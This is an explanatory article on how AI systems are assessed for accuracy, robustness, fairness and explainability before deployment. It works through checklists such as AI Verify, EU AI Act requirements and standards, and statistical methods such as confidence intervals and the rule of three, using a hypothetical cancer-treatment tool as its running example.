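# Assessing the explainability and trustworthiness of AI systems before deployment

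## What is assessed before an AI system is deployed, and where

Pre-deployment assessment examines whether an AI system does its job, how it fails, and whether anyone can follow how it produces its outputs, before people rely on it. Developers, outside testers and regulators each do part of this work, and the organisation that buys the system does, or should do, the rest. Their methods include written checklists, statistical tests, mathematical proofs, tests on simulated roads, and trials supervised by a regulator. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and much of the subject involves working out what conclusions each kind supports.

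OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments, is a convenient example. It served as a case study at a workshop that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of drugs and medical devices, held in March 2025. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, one model extracts the relevant facts from a patient's records and a second matches those facts to treatments, using national guidelines, clinical trials, drug lists and data on past cancer treatment. The clinician sees a structured summary, the proposed treatments and the steps that led to them. A hospital would want to know several things before switching it on:

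- How often does it extract the facts correctly, and how often do its suggestions match the guidelines?
- Will it still do so in six months?
- What happens when the notes are incomplete, misspelt or in another hospital's format?
- Does it make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others?
- Are the steps on the screen the ones that actually produced the suggestion?
- Do doctors who use it choose better treatments than doctors who don't?

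### The properties and their names

Accuracy is the closeness of a system's results to the true values, or to values that experts accept as true. A reliable system performs as intended, consistently, over a stated period and under stated conditions, so a figure given without the period and conditions does not measure reliability. Robustness means keeping up performance when inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, extends this definition to include keeping harm to people low in unexpected settings. For a tool like OncoFlow, the most likely such setting is a second hospital that uses different templates and abbreviations. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives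 in use.

NIST ties fairness to equality, equity and the management of harmful bias, but notes that standards of fairness vary between cultures and applications. A system whose predictions are roughly equal across demographic groups may still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities can't use it.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can present the factors behind a system's output in a form people understand. The explanation can be a written statement, a flowchart of steps, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. In the MHRA workshop report, a bar chart from SHAP, a common attribution method, ranks the words in clinical reports by their effect on what the AI extracted.

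The neighbouring terms have no consistent definitions. NIST uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system decided, and interpretability for "why". Academics at the MHRA workshop swapped the last two definitions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses explainability and interpretability interchangeably. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge the inconsistency in a technical specification published in September 2025 and use explainability as the umbrella term, which is probably the least troublesome choice.

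Interpretability then has a narrower meaning. A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can understand its criteria and decision process from its structure, as they can with a short list of rules. A model with millions of parameters does not qualify even if they can all be inspected, because nobody can work out from them how it reached a decision. Transparency, in the same specification, means communicating appropriate information about the system, such as its performance, limitations and data sources, to the people it concerns, which a vendor can do even when no one can explain the model.

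An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used to reach its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would perform better with it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead.

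Official definitions of an explanation do not always require faithfulness. In a draft of the specification circulated in March 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision without assuming that the system used them. Either one counts as an explanation if it is put in understandable form. A hospital that asks for "explanations" in its contract could therefore receive justifications.

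Explanations differ in scope as well. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, for instance by listing the rules or features that determine its outputs. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as the suggestion made for a particular patient. Participants at the MHRA workshop thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and policymakers, and local ones to clinicians. They also warned that too much detail can overload a busy reader, and recommended a summary with the option to see more.

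ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, but the definition doesn't specify which stakeholders or which expectations. NIST lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These have no common unit of measurement, and improving one can worsen another. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and in some cases a developer must give up predictive accuracy to get a more interpretable model, though the workshop report calls it a myth that this is always necessary. NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

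Averaging scores across criteria could make a very secure system look acceptable even if it treats some patients unfairly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) objects to averaging for this reason, and argues that no universal accuracy threshold could establish validity. How much evidence is enough depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether they can be reversed, and what the alternatives to the system are.

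### From a property to a deployment claim

It is easy to confuse properties, measurements and deployment claims. Robustness is a property. A measurement of it would be the drop in OncoFlow's extraction accuracy when a tester misspells a tenth of the words in a set of clinical letters. A deployment claim is a statement about how the system will behave in use, such as "This tool will cope with our hospital's letters."

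Measuring a property takes several steps, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out following a framework by Wallach and colleagues. Evaluators start with a background concept, such as medical competence, that people understand differently. They need to choose one explicit definition, build an instrument to measure it (say, a set of exam questions), and only then collect scores. Evaluators commonly skip the definition, and the paper cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which evidence that the tests measured what they were supposed to measure was often weak. Social scientists usually check whether a new test agrees with an established test of the same concept and agrees less with tests of other concepts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks, but few, if any, benchmarks have been through such validation, so the ones used for comparison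 may be as flawed as the ones being checked.

For the step from measurement to claim, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a fixed form of words. Somewhat shortened, it runs: in test environment *S*, under assumptions Λ, system *U* showed property *P* over the scenarios *C* that the testers actually ran, with a stated uncertainty. That result supports deployment claim *D* only as far as Λ justifies it. The assumptions are of six kinds, and all of them have a counterpart in the hospital:

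- Fidelity: the test letters resemble real ones in the respects that matter.
- Coverage: the testers ran the kinds of case that the claim is about.
- Observability: the logs would have shown a failure had one occurred.
- Containment: the test itself could do only limited harm.
- Transfer: there is some reason to expect the same result on this hospital's wards.
- Governance: it is clear who reviews the record and how it enters the decision.

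Under their framework, a claim can then be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it requires. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that even if one study correctly links a benchmark score to reasoning ability, and another correctly links reasoning ability to success at some job in some population, the inference from the score to success at that job can still fail.

A randomised experiment on medical chatbots shows that even a sound test of a model on its own may not indicate how well people will do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and four other doctors list the conditions that might be responsible. Given the full scenarios, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least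 one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the UK public. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one.

The 94.9% figure is a sound measure of what these models produce from a complete, well-written case, which patients often don't supply. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answers. Scores on medical exam questions on matching topics were largely uncorrelated with these results, and tests with simulated patients predicted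 them only weakly. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well do better with real people, but a higher exam score would not establish that.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to data from systems already in service. It starts from the claim and examines the conditions and assumptions under which the measurement supports it. Even a large amount of data may not show whether the claim is true if nobody designed the data collection to test it.

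### Places of assessment

The word "sandbox" causes particular confusion. In computer security it means an environment that limits what an untrusted program can reach. AI researchers also use it for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, and regulators use it for a legal arrangement. The table separates these from one another and from the other places where AI systems are commonly assessed.

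| Place | What it is | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, for comparing systems | Behaviour outside those tasks |
| Simulator | A software model of some part of the world, in which the system acts and the model responds | That the real world would respond in the same way |
| Digital twin | A virtual version of a particular physical asset, connected to it by data | That the system is safe to deploy; the connection may also give attackers a way in |
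| Testbed | Configured equipment and software for repeatable experiments on a class of systems | Behaviour with other hardware, software or workloads |
| Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) | An EU co-funded site where companies test AI and robotics in realistic conditions in one sector | Performance at every customer's site |
| Isolated software environment | A restricted space where a program runs with limited permissions | That the program is accurate, or safe with wider permissions |
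| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised arrangement in which a developer tries out a system with a regulator for a limited time | Technical soundness, unless someone also runs technical tests |

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) adds the term "technical sandbox", meaning an environment for experiments and evaluation outside the formal legal framework. A company that reports having "been through a sandbox" may therefore have run its program on an isolated server or spent months in discussion with a national authority, so the buyer has to ask which it was.

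### Who assesses, and with what access

Developers can examine more of a system than outside testers can. They hold the model's parameters, usually know the training data, and can log what pilot users do. Outside testers often get only an interface through which they send inputs and receive outputs. They can count errors and do red teaming (searching for inputs that make the system fail), but they cannot inspect the parameters or look up whether the test questions were in the training data. ISO/IEC call this a closed box and distinguish it from an opaque box, a model that is not intelligible in itself. People call both "black boxes". A contract can give testers access to the inside of a closed box, but an opaque box is unintelligible even to its developer, who already has that access.

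Regulators tend to depend on evidence that others produce. In the EU AI Act's sandboxes, as Buscemi and colleagues describe them, the national authority reviews applications, interprets the law and monitors the trial. It does not carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. The developer may bring test results from its own staff or a third party. If the sandbox includes hands-on testing, the authority needs technical experts, as employees or contractors.

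The buyer is best placed to assess how people use the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* divides responsibility accordingly. The provider supplies evidence of capabilities and known limitations, the deploying organisation justifies using the system in its own setting, and a designated assessor examines whether the evidence supports that use. OncoFlow's developer could measure extraction accuracy thoroughly and still not know whether doctors at a given hospital read the steps on the screen or skip to the suggestion.

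### Language models as an object of test

A classifier that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" has only two possible outputs to mark, but a large language model produces free text, so a tester has to decide what counts as a good answer. The text may also contain hallucinations, which are statements that seem sound but are false or unsupported by the model's sources. Making the model pick from a list simplifies marking but changes what is being tested. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) raise this objection to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The original test required an answer of A, B, C or D and suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how people consult a chatbot. To measure the effect of the format, their partial replication tested five leading models on 17 scenarios in both styles, with 1,275 exam-style trials and 850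 trials using messages like those a patient might write.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of how well three chatbots find medical studies, therefore ran each prompt four times. It also varied the stated role of the user while keeping the rest of the wording as constant as possible. Small changes in wording can greatly change the answer. Bean and colleagues found two participants who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Consistent models can still be unsafe. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of three models, but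 all three made major safety errors.

The last difficulty is the number of uses a general-purpose chatbot can have. The scan classifier has one job, so a tester can at least try to collect the kinds of scans it will be given. Nobody can do the same for a chatbot's requests, because its users decide what it is for. The respiratory study therefore limits its findings to the prompts, model configurations, interfaces and period it tested. A hospital can similarly assess one use at a time, with its own instructions to the model, its own interface and its own staff, and test again when the supplier changes the model.

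## Checklists, documents and testing toolkits

A hospital that is considering OncoFlow will probably see the supplier's documents before it runs any test of its own. The folder might contain:

- policies on how the company develops, approves and withdraws its AI systems
- a risk file, which lists the ways the tool could do harm, how likely and how serious each one is, what the developer has done about it and what risk remains
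- data records, which trace where the training and test data came from, who labelled them and how they have changed
- a model card or system card, a short summary of what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it performs poorly
- an explainability statement, which describes in ordinary language how the system arrives at its outputs and who is responsible for it

An assessor who has only the developer's documents can check that none are missing and that they agree with one another. Without access to the software, the assessor can still discover, for example, that the model card describes version 3 of the tool while the accuracy figures come from version 2. But the assessor has to trust that the test set was fair, that the risk file includes every hazard the developers knew about, and that staff follow the policies. If the developer has kept the code, parameters and test data for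 each version, an assessor can rerun the tests instead of relying on a description of them.

*Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, a checklist from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls for explanation tools that offer people "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable" accounts of the logic behind an output. An assessor can judge whether an account is plausible and easy to understand by reading it, but has to test the model to find out whether the account is faithful. The checklist also calls for a record of how each update changed the model's outputs, and for clarity about who validates explainability.

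The *Assurance Reporting Checklist* (2024), from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in the United States, turns principles in five areas, including safety and fairness, into yes/no questions. Developers first answer the questions about their own system, and an independent reviewer can then use those answers.

### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a longer checklist with accompanying software, and both are publicly available. Singapore's government launched it in May 2022 after consulting Google, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and other companies. The government released the code in June 2023 and extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025.

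The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists desired outcomes for each principle, one or more processes for each outcome, and the evidence that would confirm each process. Under reproducibility, for example, one outcome is that a company using a black-box or third-party model assesses the vendor's claim about accuracy. The process is to assemble a test set and run the model on it, and the evidence is a document recording the assessment. The company then marks the process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add comments.

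A hospital buying OncoFlow would learn a lot from that exercise, but the tick shows only that it carried out the assessment. The hospital could truthfully tick "Yes" even after finding that the vendor's claim was false. The company also sets its own limits for some checks. To test repeatability, for example, it runs the model several times on the same input and sees whether the outputs stay within a range the system's owner accepts.

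The number of checks depends on the version. The table covers the older checklist for classification models, the part of the 2025 document that applies to generative AI, and the framework's current web page.

| Principle | Older checklist | 2025 document, generative AI | Current web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 15 | 10 | 10 |
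| Safety | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 85 | 104 | 106 |

The "85 testable criteria" in the toolkit's documentation make up the older checklist, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* breaks down by principle. The 106 checks on the foundation's web page appear to be from the generative AI version, since seven of the page's eleven counts match that version exactly. The other four differ by two to four checks, for no obvious reason. The full 2025 document contains 112 processes, eight of which apply only to traditional AI.

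There is one check for explainability and 17 for safety, but these counts are a poor guide to importance. One safety check is about keeping a backup server, while another covers all benchmarking and red teaming for harmful output. Transparency also includes some checks on explanations, such as telling people which factors led to a decision.

The content of the explainability check is a bigger problem. The check requires the company to prefer models that explain their output better and to document its reasons if it chooses a less explainable one. The process mentions techniques such as counterfactual prompts (changing the prompt to see how the answer changes), but the only evidence it lists is the rationale, risk assessment and trade-offs behind the choice of model. A developer of generative AI can therefore complete the explainability part without testing any explanations. The document's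 example of a more explainable model is one with open weights (parameters that anyone can download), which confuses access to a model with the ability to explain its output.

### What the AI Verify software tests

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists tests for fairness, robustness and explainability in the AI Verify toolkit. A company loads its model as a file, and the toolkit feeds the model data and records the outputs. The toolkit covers only traditional models, and Singapore has separate tools and guidelines for generative applications.

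The fairness tests compare error rates between groups. For a model that predicts loan defaults, false negative rate parity compares the share of defaulters the model missed among, say, men and women. The toolkit offers eight such measures. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so the company uses a decision tree to help it choose.

To test robustness, the toolkit compares a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. It can apply common corruptions, such as blur, to images. It can also run a boundary attack, which adds enough noise to an input to make the model get it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can while the model's answer stays wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* advises caution when using this attack on tabular data, because the method was designed for images and is not well tested on tables. Because the attack searches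 for failures, accuracy under attack is a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday messy records.

Three methods help explain models that work on tables. A partial dependence plot sets one feature, such as an applicant's income, to the same value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects divides the feature's range into small intervals, measures how predictions change across each interval, and adds up the changes. SHAP uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

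None of the three has a pass mark. The user runs the test and places the resulting chart in a report, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Explainability Tests* describes for partial dependence. This is deliberate and applies to the whole toolkit, which does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail", according to the Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023).

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a dummy report on an invented company's loan-default model. Its numbers don't describe a real system, but its wording shows what kind of conclusions a reader can expect. The explainability chart ranks eight features by their SHAP values, including gender and race. The accompanying text discusses whether the company should share these factors with stakeholders, but not whether a lender should use them. On fairness, the report recommends no further action if the company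 considers the gaps between groups negligible and acceptable.

The robustness chart shows 50% accuracy on the original data and 26% on the altered data. The commentary treats the drop as large and suggests ways to reduce it, but does not mention that 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The summary page lists all three tests as "successfully run", which a hurried reader could mistake for a pass. The dummy company also answered "No" to the check on preferring interpretable models, although the model in the report is a logistic regression, which is relatively easy to interpret. Answers on the form can overstate or understate the model's actual properties.

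### What the EU AI Act requires

AI Verify is voluntary. The EU AI Act will make much of the same paperwork compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools and AI in certain regulated products. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for the system itself.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance |
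| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to interpret and use the output |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

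Article 9 goes further than AI Verify by requiring providers to set thresholds before testing, although providers still choose what those thresholds are. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure for it.

Article 13 is the most relevant to explainability. A provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations using it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. The article does not require a feature attribution or a reason for every output, or define how well a user must understand the system. A provider of an opaque model could arguably comply by giving clear guidance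 on when to distrust it.

For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It is therefore possible that nobody outside the company reads the documentation for a hiring tool before launch. A provider of a biometric system can assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body. OncoFlow would probably be in this group if its developer sold it in the EU as a medical device.

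These high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those in products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. The law also simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", the next size up, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

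Providers need the standards because the Act's wording is so general. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them, and the Commission then checks whether they reflect the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

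CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it has been a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system, a separate duty under Article 17, so following it in full creates no presumption that a particular system is accurate or robust.

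Standards closer to Articles 9 to 15 are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May 2026, along with drafts on cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*). The logging draft reached that stage more than fifteen months after its due date. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 and the logging standard at the end of May, about six months before the first deadline, and the Commission must still review both. To save time, the two bodies decided in October 2025 that selected standards could skip the final vote if the comment round went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that when a standard skips the vote, comments from that round must wait for the next version, so the first editions may come out with known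 problems.

### Certified organisations and tested systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers the organisation, or a stated part of it, but not any model, so a certified company could still sell a dangerous triage tool. The certificate is still of some use to a buyer, because a company without these routines is less likely to notice when its product gets worse.

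The AI assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in Germany, published in German in 2021 and later in English, connects documents to tests more closely. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The developer first works out how much harm a failure in each area could do, and can set aside, with reasons, any area where it could do little. For the rest, the developer analyses the risks, sets criteria (measurable ones where possible), documents the measures taken, and argues from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment ends with a judgement across all six areas, because a measure that helps in one can harm another.

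For OncoFlow, a general worry about reliability would become a maximum rate of missed drug allergies on a described set of letters, alongside a test result. An assessor could then dispute the limit, the letters or the result. As with Article 9, the developer proposes the limit, so the assessor needs to know enough oncology to tell whether it is too lenient.

### Whether checklists find faults

Researchers could evaluate checklists and audits much as they evaluate a medical screening test. They would give assessors the documents for systems with known faults, then count the faults found, the faults missed and the false alarms. Published evidence of this kind is scarce, so the case for and against these methods rests mostly on argument. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of AI governance tools from around the world, proposes an environment for evaluating the tools themselves.

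Critics object that checklists reward paperwork, and the AI Verify document partly supports them. Only five of its 112 processes call for values from a testing tool. The other 107 accept documentary evidence, though some of those documents would describe tests. A company with excellent policies and a mediocre model can tick more boxes than a small firm that has tested its model thoroughly but documented little. A uniform list also fits some systems badly. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, says that rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots need different approaches to testing.

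Defenders reply that documents establish who is responsible and make later checks possible. In the UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, senior owners and governance boards decide whether to go ahead based on evidence that outside assessors can review. If OncoFlow started overlooking allergies after an update, investigators could use logs and version records to identify which model made each suggestion and rerun it on the same notes. The risk file would show whether anyone had foreseen the problem and who had accepted the risk.

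That reply is convincing for logs, version histories and signed risk decisions, because someone can later check them against events. It is much weaker for general policies, which a company can satisfy on paper however its model behaves. If a hospital has time for only one more request to the supplier, it should probably ask for the test set.

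## Statistical tests and mathematical proofs of reliability

The hospital can measure OncoFlow's errors itself if it has a test set. The basic method is to run the tool on held-out data, meaning cases the developer did not use to train or tune it, and compare the results with expert-checked answers. A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so its score on those cases is a poor predictor of its performance on new ones.

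The sample also has to resemble the cases the tool will receive. If the supplier collected its letters at one teaching hospital and excluded badly scanned letters and patients with two cancers, the result applies only to cleanly scanned letters from that hospital about patients with one cancer.

### Error rates and the groups behind them

Say OncoFlow gets at least one fact wrong in 50 of 1,000 letters. The measured error rate is 5%, but a different 1,000 letters would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

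*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. If many testers drew their own samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many letters. The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. If the sample is unrepresentative or the experts' answers are wrong, collecting more of the same letters won't help.

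An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 900 of the letters concern patients who spoke to their doctor directly, and 100 concern patients who used an interpreter. OncoFlow makes errors in 27 letters from the larger group (3%) and 23 from the smaller (23%). The overall rate is still 5%, but a hospital where half the patients use interpreters should expect about 13%. The interval for the smaller group runs from 15% to 31%, so testers would need more letters from that group to get a precise figure. Testers also have to think of a group before they can check it, and if they check twenty groups, one or two may show high error rates by chance.

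### Calibration and two kinds of fairness

Many models give a probability with each prediction. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the patients it gives an 80% chance of relapse, about 80% relapse. To check this, a tester groups the predictions by probability and counts the outcomes in each group. A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful, because if 30% of patients relapse, a model that gives everyone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

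One fairness metric, equal error rates, requires a model to miss the same share of relapses in each group and to raise false alarms about the same share of patients who stay well. Another, predictive parity, requires its warnings to be equally likely to be right in each group. These requirements can conflict. Suppose a model looks for likely relapses in two groups of 100 patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
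|---|---|---|
| Patients who relapse | 50 | 20 |
| Relapses the model flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Patients who stay well | 50 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Warnings that are right | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The error rates are equal, but a warning is much less trustworthy in group B. If the screen showed "89% likely to relapse" beside every warning, that number would be calibrated for group A and far too high for group B. To make 89% of group B's warnings correct while still catching 16 relapses, the developer would have to cut the false alarms from eight to two. The false alarm rate would then be 2.5% in group B and 10% in group A.

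The conflict comes from the different relapse rates. The odds that a warning is right equal the share of relapses flagged divided by the false alarm rate, times the group's odds of relapse. This gives 8 × 1, or 8 to 1, for group A and 8 × ¼, or 2 to 1, for group B. As long as the groups relapse at different rates and the model raises some false alarms, a developer cannot equalise both measures, however good the training data are.

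Somebody therefore has to choose between equal miss rates and equally trustworthy warnings, and the choice depends on what follows a warning. Equal miss rates probably matter more if the patient gets an extra scan, but the case for equally trustworthy warnings is stronger if the patient gets toxic chemotherapy.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures, such as a missed drug allergy, are so serious that the hospital wants to see none at all. The interval formula above is useless when the tester finds no failures, because it gives a width of zero. But the tester can still work out how high the true failure rate could be without making it very unlikely to find none.

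If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean letters, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testers in one of the UK's AI Airlock trials found no hallucinations in 436 answers, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.7%.

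To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 letters, the hospital must check about 30,000 letters and find no failures. If a clinician takes two minutes to check each letter, that is 1,000 hours of work. If one letter fails, the hospital must check about 47,000 in total.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

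That is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect test record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and the miles needed to show that the cars are safer than human drivers if they are in fact 20% safer. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
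|---|---|---|---|
| Human failures per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than that, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a rate of that size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a car 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars had a death rate only 5% lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. The human rate has also been changing, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the cars' death rate before launch, and they recommend adding simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

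A larger fleet would need less time to complete the test, but it would have to drive the same number of miles. A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover 275 million miles in six months, but it would be hard to call that a pre-deployment test with so many cars already on the road. A developer could instead count crashes, which are common enough to measure, rather than deaths, but would then have to assume that the cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers'.

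All these calculations rest on assumptions that may be hard to check. The trials have to be independent. If OncoFlow fails on one letter template, it will probably fail on every letter that uses it, so 30,000 letters written on 40 templates may provide little more evidence about this kind of failure than 40 trials would. With 40 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate. The checker also has to notice the failures, because if OncoFlow misses an allergy and the checker overlooks the error, the letter counts as a clean trial.

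The system also has to stay the same. If the supplier updates the model after 20,000 clean letters, the hospital can't carry on counting from there. The old results are still some evidence of reliability if the change is small, but the hospital can't use the formula to work out how much.

Finally, the conditions in use have to match those in the test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a road-sign classifier that was trained on German signs and got 96.5% of German test images right. On types of sign that the countries share, it got 88.2% right in Belgium and 81.5% in China. A narrow confidence interval around the German figure would not have revealed this drop in accuracy. Hospitals have had similar trouble with medical models that did well in testing.

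### Average accuracy and consistency

A model that answers 98% of questions correctly might always fail on the same 2%, or it might have a 2% chance of getting any question wrong. A tester can tell the difference by asking every question four times and counting only those the model answers correctly every time. The score stays at 98% if the model always fails on the same questions, but falls to 0.98⁴, or about 92%, if its errors are random.

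Random slips and consistent errors also need different remedies. A developer can reduce random slips by running the model three times and taking the majority answer, which would cut a 2% error rate to about 0.1%. Voting doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, but a tester who finds them can at least warn users.

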